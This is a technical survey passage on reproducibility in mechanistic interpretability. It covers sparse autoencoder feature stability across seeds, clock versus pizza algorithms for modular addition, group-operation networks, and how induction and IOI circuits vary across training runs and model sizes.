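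$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z$ has one number for each feature, saying how strongly it is active, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. The function $\sigma$ helps to keep most of $z$ at zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to describe what they have in common.

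An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a seed separate from the model's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only this seed. Because the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with one in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the directions the features read and once with the directions they write, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and unrelated directions in a space this large have a cosine near 0.

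Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are hard to interpret, but some have clear meanings. One activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and nothing similar turned up in the second SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

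SAEs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features with each other, and longer training increased this fraction. SAEs that encourage sparsity by penalizing total activity agreed more than those that fix the number of active features at $k$. Earlier studies of penalty-trained SAEs on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of features were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at what differs between seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the models and SAEs differ, and perhaps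 also because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that features write. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. About half the features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while descriptions of stable ones more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

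Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they occupied a similar part of the activation space in every SAE. For example, suppose one SAE describes a flat plane with two arrows pointing north and east, while another uses arrows pointing northeast and southeast. None of the arrows match, since the closest pairs are 45 degrees apart, but either pair can be combined to reach any point on the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Different SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

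This explains some of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied a part of the space whose effective dimension was about 60% of the whole, which is much less restrictive than a plane in 32 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. More training doesn't seem to eliminate unstable features, since their share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

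The most useful control was a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score well, but hardly any of the features were stable across seeds. A plausible description therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and repeating the analysis with different seeds can reveal when it doesn't.

### Attempts at repeatable answers

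One approach is to repeat an unstable search many times and keep only what it finds consistently. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run the search on what is left, and do this again and again. They put a component in the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs include it, and leave it out if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise the method makes no decision about that component. They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same after any

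$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, for example, $r$ is 5. The resulting circuits in GPT-2 small had up to 80% fewer connections than those from a single search and were at least as accurate.

The guarantee covers small changes to the examples. It doesn't rule out other circuits that work, and a different search algorithm could find one with an equally good certificate.

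Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training SAEs. In Pythia-70M, the fraction of features shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. These percentages count only features still in use, and the penalty eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features at one setting. If the percentages hold there, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.

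Parameter decomposition breaks up the model's weights instead of its activity. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

where each piece reads the direction $V_c$ from its input and writes the direction $U_c$. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. It must also be possible to remove any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need without changing the output, even if an adversary chooses the combination. These requirements are stricter than those for a circuit, which only has to work when everything else is gone. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

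The stricter requirements did not make the answer unique. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that complete decompositions of that model from different seeds had average best-match cosines of only 0.48 for the directions the pieces write and 0.51 for those they read. They found strong agreement between two seeds when they decomposed only the parts that process two short lines of code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They also decomposed the model for each line separately, and 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint decomposition had a close match in at least one of the separate ones. These results are encouraging but cover only two memorized lines of code. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that when a model does something in several redundant ways, the method may find only some of them.

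### The baseline for comparing two models

None of these methods is repeatable enough for a researcher to assume that analyzing one model twice would give the same result. Anyone comparing two models should therefore analyze each at least twice and check whether the results differ more between the models than between repeated analyses of the same model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' study of word frequencies shows how much this can change a conclusion. They compared circuits from different frequency bands, and also circuits from separate samples of the same band. The table gives the average Jaccard index for both comparisons.

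| Model | Same band, different samples | Different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The index of 0.366 for Pythia-1.4B does not show that the model uses largely different circuits for rare and common words, because two analyses of the same frequency band reach only 0.385. Almost all of the apparent difference is present without any change in frequency. This baseline also varies between models. An index of 0.4 would be very low for two circuits from Pythia-70M but normal for two from Pythia-1.4B, so a fixed threshold can't be used to decide whether two circuits match.

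The repetitions have to vary whatever could differ by accident between the two analyses, such as the choice of sentences or the random start of the search. Some search methods always return the same circuit for the same sentences, so rerunning them unchanged would give perfect agreement and a meaningless baseline. Reusing a seed can also inflate agreement. An earlier study matched SAE features between neighboring layers of the Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose point out that all the SAEs it used had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the result.

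High overlap also needs to be compared with a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the ARC test questions, while circuits made of individual neurons are more specific to their task. Two models whose IOI circuits match well may therefore share only components used for nearly every task. To rule this out, a researcher can check whether the IOI circuits match each other better than they match circuits for other tasks.

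Matching parts between models from different training runs can introduce errors, so repeated analyses of a single model should go through the same matching. If two SAEs trained on one copy of Llama 3 8B share 30% of their features, a 25% overlap between two different models would be little evidence that the models represent different things.

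## Whether networks trained alike learn the same algorithm

Small networks trained on arithmetic avoid several of these problems. A network that adds two numbers from 0 to 58 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs, so researchers can test every one. They can also often write the network's algorithm as a formula. They can then train many such networks and compare the formulas.

### The clock algorithm

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, 4 + 5 gives 2. Hours on a clock add the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

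Neel Nanda and colleagues found a small transformer that added numbers modulo $p$ by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 4 is at 205.7 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9, which is the position of 2.

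The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so adding two angles requires multiplication:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct.

A single circle would be unreliable because, with $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, the numbers on either side of the correct answer score 0.994, almost as much as the correct answer. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the network does the same computation on several circles with different frequencies at once and adds up the scores. Only the correct answer gets the maximum score on every circle.

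### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found that other networks start with the same circles but average the two points instead of adding their angles. The result is a point inside the circle, hence the name "pizza". With $p = 7$, the numbers 0 and 3 are at 0 and 154.3 degrees, and their midpoint is at 77.1 degrees, half the angle of the correct answer, so the network has to double the angle. The pair 5 and 5 has the same answer, 3, but its midpoint is at 257.1 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle. Doubling that gives 514.3 degrees, a full turn plus 154.3, so both pairs end up at 3.

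Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. The formula $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ does it roughly, and ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, \cdot)$, can easily compute absolute values. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out more precisely how a layer of such neurons does it. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi$, the angle at which it responds most, and their combined output approximates the integral

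$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0, \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron adds the area of one thin rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under the curve. In the network studied most closely, the sum was off by only 3% to 5%.

The midpoint is close to the center when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, and this weakens the score. The pizza score is the clock score times an extra factor:

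$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The table shows the score of the correct answer for $p = 7$ and $k = 1$.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 and 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Both algorithms always rank the correct answer first, but pizza does so by a smaller margin. For inputs 0 and 3, the next-best answers score 0.62 under clock and 0.14 under pizza, so the correct answer leads by 0.38 under clock and 0.08 under pizza. The two networks behave identically if behavior means only the chosen answer, but not if it includes the scores, which a researcher could use to tell them apart without looking inside.

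Using several circles makes this harder. Suppose a pizza network with $p = 7$ gives equal weight to the frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer for 0 and 3 then scores 0.22 + 0.90 + 0.62 = 1.75. Any other pair of different numbers gives the same total, because each pair is far apart on one circle and close together on another. Only pairs of equal numbers score differently, at 3.

### Which networks learned which

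Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add pairs of numbers modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. Their main variable was the attention rate $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the attention heads work normally, and at $\alpha = 0$ they give both numbers the same weight, whatever the numbers are. Values in between mix the two. They also varied the network's width from 32 to 512 and its depth from one to four layers.

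They used two measures to classify the networks. Gradient symmetry compares how the scores respond to a small change in the first number's vector and in the second's. Averaging treats the two vectors alike, so pizza should score near 100%, while multiplication makes the effect of one depend on the other. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on $a - b$, as in pizza, and closer to 1 if it doesn't. They describe one typical network of each kind in detail:

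| | Fixed attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91% | 100% |
| Algorithm, according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

One-layer networks with circular embeddings learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues argue that normal attention lets a network multiply, which favors the clock algorithm, while wider layers make the pizza algorithm relatively stronger. After several tries, they found a network of width 1,024 that used the pizza algorithm even with normal attention.

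These results mostly show that changing the architecture can change the algorithm. They are weaker evidence about networks that differ only in their random seed, although near the boundary the seed could plausibly determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that some networks there may be hybrids, using the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

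The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left detailed analysis of these for later.

Yip and colleagues found that a network's outputs can be a poor guide to its algorithm. They studied a network with fixed attention, which should use the pizza algorithm. The clock formula fitted its scores better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for pizza, so someone who saw only the scores would probably have chosen clock. But when they isolated the part of the scores that comes from the neurons' absolute values, pizza fitted better, at 0.99 against 0.85. The rest of the scores comes mostly from a weaker signal in each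 neuron at twice its main frequency. This signal raises the correct answer's score just where pizza is weak, which makes the total look more like a clock.

### What changes with the seed

Yip and colleagues also trained this kind of network with 151 random seeds, which tests repeatability more directly. Most of the networks used three to five main frequencies, but these varied from run to run, and all the possible frequencies were about equally common. In 100 of the networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the integral requires. In 78 of those 100, the output phases were close to twice the input phases on every circle. The account therefore fits many of the runs well but not all, and a poor fit doesn't show what a network does instead.

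He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why the frequencies depend on the seed. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and one frequency comes to dominate during training. He and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, this is the frequency that starts with the best combination of large size and well-aligned input and output phases.

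In their experiments, with $p = 23$ and 512 neurons, the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies. Two networks trained from different seeds would then differ largely in which neuron has which frequency, and much of that difference is only a renumbering of the neurons. Networks that use only four frequencies can differ more, because another run may use a different four.

Even this difference in frequency is smaller than it looks, because renaming the numbers can turn one frequency into another. On a circle with $p = 7$ and $k = 2$, the numbers appear in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. If we rename them 0 to 6 in that order, we get the circle for $k = 1$, and addition still works. When $p$ is prime, we can do this for any two frequencies. So the claim that a network adds numbers on a few circles can still hold for the next seed, even though the claim that it uses frequency 12 may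 not.

### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set that has an identity element, inverses and a few other properties. Another example is the operation of the group $S_5$, whose elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed one family of algorithms for all finite groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network converts both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

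$$\text{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. If $c$ is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

$S_5$ has several basic representations of this kind. The smallest useful one, the sign, assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed in most detail, these two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, and removing the other 15% did not hurt the network's performance.

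They then tested two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this family of algorithms. But the choice of representations varied, so they accepted weak universality and rejected strong universality. Over 50 seeds on $S_5$, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Three others appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 representation never did. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Unlike the frequencies in modular addition with a prime $p$, these representations are not interchangeable. For example, the sign alone can't identify the answer, because half of the 120 rearrangements share each sign.

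Some representations were much more common than others, so the choice wasn't completely random either. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simpler representations, and smaller ones did tend to be more common. But many networks learned 5 × 5 representations even though 4 × 4 ones would have been enough.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup for $S_5$ and $S_6$ and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons test simple statements about the result, such as whether object 5 ends up in position 1. A neuron receives one number from the first rearrangement and another from the second, and the two cancel exactly when the statement is true, so if the neuron fires, the statement must be false. With five objects and five positions there are 25 such statements, which are enough to identify any rearrangement.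 The rearrangements that make a given statement true form a coset.

Two teams trained the same kind of network and reached explanations that seemed incompatible, though they agreed on some details, including neurons that track the sign. Stander and colleagues remark that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in conclusions even in such a simple setting.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) combines parts of both accounts. The networks do use representations, but the matrices also rearrange a small set of learned vectors. The standard representation of $S_5$ has five of these vectors, and the neurons correspond to pairs of them. There are 25 ordered pairs, the same as the number of facts about which object is in which position.

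Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. This was three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their $S_5$ networks. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave a useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof too loose. The original disagreement therefore seems to have arisen mainly because each earlier explanation only partly described similar networks, not because the networks had learned two different algorithms.

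### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are also two versions of one algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which divides a large modular sum into smaller ones. To add 50 and 51 modulo 91, we can use the factors 7 and 13:

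1. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, so the answer has remainder 3.
2. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer has remainder 10.
3. The only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders is 10.

Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, such as 3, 10, 17 and so on, and these sets are also cosets. A neuron whose input weights follow a cosine of frequency 13 can detect them, because $\cos(2\pi \cdot 13a/91) = \cos(2\pi a/7)$ depends only on $a$ modulo 7.

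A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't help. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle of some frequency. Suppose the answer modulo 7 is 1. On the circle with frequency 1, a cosine centered on 1 is positive for 0, 1 and 2. On the circle with frequency 2, it is positive for 4, 1 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. The network adds the scores from its circles rather than taking the overlap directly. With clock scores on these two circles, the correct answer gets 2 and the runner-up gets 0.40, a much larger lead than one circle gives.

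They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p = 59$, their formula implies that five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer leads every other answer by more than 0.5.

To test the account, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons' activity with fitted sums of cosines, the networks stayed accurate over a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which does have smaller factors, all the architectures tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

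McCracken and colleagues originally hypothesized that networks would learn the exact theorem when the modulus had suitable factors. But networks often learned just one frequency that matched a factor, along with others that didn't, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues then broadened the hypothesis to include approximate cosets. This was reasonable given the data, but it made the hypothesis easier to satisfy.

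### One mechanism or two

The account does more than restate the task, because it would not fit a network that had memorized all 3,481 sums or one that used a different kind of representation for each number. Its scope is limited, however. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, like those of He and colleagues, use about $p/2$ frequencies, which is far more than a logarithmic number.

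But the abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines the two angles, so it can't settle whether clock and pizza are different. McCracken and colleagues write that an abstract algorithm "leaves room for different low-level implementations", and they give clock and pizza circuits as examples. Their theorem that neurons respond to approximate cosets doesn't distinguish them either. They note in their appendix that every neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies the theorem, and both algorithms use such neurons.

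An interchange intervention could test the missing step. We could run a network with $p = 7$ and one circle on 0 and 3, but replace its combined vector with the one it produces for 5 and 5. Both pairs sum to 3 modulo 7. In a clock network the combined vector depends only on the sum, so the swap should change nothing. In a pizza network the swap makes the vector longer, and the correct answer's score should rise from 0.22 to 1. Someone who described the networks only in terms of circles and approximate cosets would predict the same answer in both cases and count the networks as equivalent.

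Whether two networks match therefore depends on which details the comparison includes, as Sun and Toneva argued for their sorting networks. If Zhong and colleagues' distinction is right, the comparison looks like this:

| What has to match | A clock and a pizza network | Two pizza networks with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer | Yes | Yes |
| Several circles whose scores add up | Yes | Yes |
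| The way of combining two angles | No | Yes |
| The frequencies | Usually not | Usually not |
| Which neuron has which frequency | No | No |

The approximate Chinese remainder account describes the second row. It supports the claim that these networks share an algorithm at that level, and an explanation at that level would transfer between them. A researcher could not use that explanation to predict which inputs a network is least confident about, because confidence depends on how the network combines the angles.

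Other details can also differ without affecting the account. He et al. found input weights that followed cosine curves almost perfectly, but *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that similar networks learned weights closer to square waves, which jump between two values. The relationship between the phases was the same in both studies. It also mostly held in networks that got only 0.4% of the answers right because their training labels were so noisy. Idealized networks built from the phases of these noisily trained networks got 95.8% right. Networks can evidently share much of an algorithm's structure even when their behavior is very different.

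*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found circular patterns in a transformer and in two simpler networks with different activation functions, and described such patterns as universal. But the experiment used one seed, and networks using either the clock or the pizza algorithm would have these patterns.

### Do clock networks exist?

Several of the same researchers later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the networks with normal attention don't use the clock algorithm at all. They examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the network had already added the angles, these inputs should form a circle. Instead they formed a filled disc, as in the pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of their variation.

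They also trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. The pattern was nearly the same in networks with fixed attention and networks with normal attention, and most neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were at the same place on the circle. If this is right, the two architectures share even the step that was supposed to distinguish them.

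Some of the paper's own results count against a complete match. The two attention types differed by only 0.03 in the positions of the neurons' strongest responses but by 0.78 in gradient symmetry, on a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. A network whose output depended only on the sum of the two embeddings would have perfectly symmetric gradients. Zhong and colleagues' clock network had a symmetry of 33%, so its output must also depend on something else. The later paper also reports that some neurons in networks with normal attention contain a second signal that depends on $a + b$, as in a clock. The researchers regard attention in these networks as a weak way of multiplying.

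The researchers extend the claim to a third architecture, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its neurons keep the two circles separate, so their inputs form the surface of a doughnut instead of a disc. They count this as the same solution because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc, and all the networks then turn two positions on circles into one. But any network that represents its inputs and its answer on circles has to do the latter, so the shared description gives little information beyond the fact that the networks add correctly.

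The dispute over normal attention is narrower and should be easier to resolve. Researchers could remove the second signal from the neurons that have it and check whether the scores start to depend on $a - b$. If they do, the signal performs part of a clock's computation, despite being a small part of the network's activity. If nothing changes, the case for a single mechanism becomes much stronger.

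## Whether the same components do the work in other runs and sizes

Researchers can write down a small network's algorithm for modular addition as a formula, but nobody can do this for a language model, so they usually compare what each attention head does, when it formed, which layer it is in, and how many heads a task needs. Two models can match on some of these and differ on others.

### Induction heads

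After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that this takes two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The position of "sat" now also contains the information that "cat" came before it.
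2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that "cat" came before. It finds "sat" and raises the logit of that word.

Induction works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it with random ones. Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. The definition doesn't depend on the head's number or layer, so it applies to any transformer.

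Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. One-layer models never formed them, as expected, since the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. The researchers also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the token before a position without help from an earlier head. One-layer models then improved the way deeper models normally do, and deeper models improved earlier than usual.

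The models got better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (the usual unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 while the induction heads formed, and the final value was similar for models of many sizes. In small models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the improvement. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints each, so the evidence for them is correlational.

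Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ran ablations in six models with 124 million to 7 billion weights, trained on three collections of text. In the smallest, which has GPT-2's architecture, removing six attention heads lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing six other heads from the same layers lowered it only to 10.6%. Three of the first six were induction heads, and removing them caused most of the drop. The other three attended to the previous token.

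Xu reports that a circuit of three to six induction heads is necessary in every model tested. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models, because they got only 1% to 5% of these sequences right before any ablation. The number of heads also depends on how much attention a head must give the right token to be counted. Pythia-1B has three such heads if the cutoff is 50 times the level expected from uniform attention, and six if it is 30 times.

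### The same timing in different layers

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. Trott examined when and where these previous-token heads form in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Trott ran each model on ten English stories and scored each head by the average share of attention that went from a token to the one just before it, leaving out the first token of each sentence. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

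Trott recorded the highest score in each model at 16 checkpoints. It rose sharply around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, in all 36 runs. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across runs and sizes. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. The score rose slightly earlier and reached a higher level in larger models.

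The layer where these heads formed was much less consistent. In the 14-million-weight model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Xu found one head that attends extremely selectively to the previous token in each of three models. It was in layer 3 of 12 in Pythia-160M, layer 5 of 24 in Pythia-410M, and layer 6 of 12 in the model with GPT-2's architecture. Relative to the number of layers, the two Pythia heads are at similar depths, but the third is about twice as deep.

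The timing may vary more between seeds than it appears to. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed a few hundred steps apart in two seeds could appear to have formed at the same time. Trott's measure also follows whichever head scores highest at each checkpoint, so it can stay level while one head replaces another.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) also compares heads by their attention scores, because these describe relations between tokens and so can be compared directly across seeds, unlike directions in the residual stream. But two heads with the same attention pattern can pass on different information.

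### The IOI circuit across training and sizes

The best evidence that an algorithm lasts while its heads change comes from Tigges and colleagues, who studied the IOI task in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. They first took apart the finished Pythia-160M, following the method that Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a Pythia model goes through three steps:

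1. Induction heads, and in some models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads bring this information to the last position and steer later heads away from "John". (The S stands for "subject", the name that occurs twice.)
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

For each step, the researchers ablated the heads of the expected type and divided the damage by the damage from ablating every head that could contribute to that step. If a model switched to a different algorithm, other heads would carry out the step and this percentage would drop. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. At every model size they tested, it stayed roughly level from the time the circuit formed to the end of training.

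The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task stayed about the same. The timing was again fairly regular across model sizes, with name movers forming after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

Some parts of the circuit differed between models. Duplicate-token heads contributed in the larger models but not in Pythia-160M. Copy-suppression heads helped performance in Pythia but hurt it in GPT-2 small, where they lowered the logit of the correct name. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size for IOI.

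A score of 50% allows for other mechanisms that Tigges and colleagues did not describe. They also studied only one run of each size, and all the models were trained on the same text in the same order. The consistency across sizes could therefore come partly from the shared training setup.

The type of attention head that a task depends on most can differ between model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Indirect object identification (IOI) depended most on previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve task-model combinations matched in both the leading type of head and the size of its effect.

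The three models could still follow the same steps. If several heads can do one step, ablating some of them does little damage and the step looks unimportant. A model with spare name movers would then seem to depend mostly on its S-inhibition heads. But disabling the behavior would still require targeting a different type of head in each model.

### Agreement circuits that keep changing

Yao and colleagues followed subject-verb agreement through training in ten seeds of Pythia-410M and in Pythia-1B. The ten seeds' median accuracy on the sentence pairs was 96.9% at step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and 91.7% at the end. Their median agreement gap barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39. Someone who tested only the behavior would conclude that little happened after step 2,000.

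The circuits usually shrank until about halfway through training, then leveled off in size. To measure size, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position by their estimated contribution to agreement, then counted how many of the top neurons they needed for a set that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so small changes in the count mean little.

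The sets did not shrink steadily. In Pythia-1B, the set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then grew back to 41 by step 50,000. But most of the important neurons stayed the same, and 18 of the 21 were still in the set at the end. In the ten smaller models, a median of 85% of the neurons in a run's smallest set were in every set from that run after step 8,000.

Two of the ten seeds went in the other direction late in training. The number of neurons jumped at about step 83,000 in one and step 123,000 in the other, just when their training error spiked. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified these two runs as outliers because of their poor test scores.

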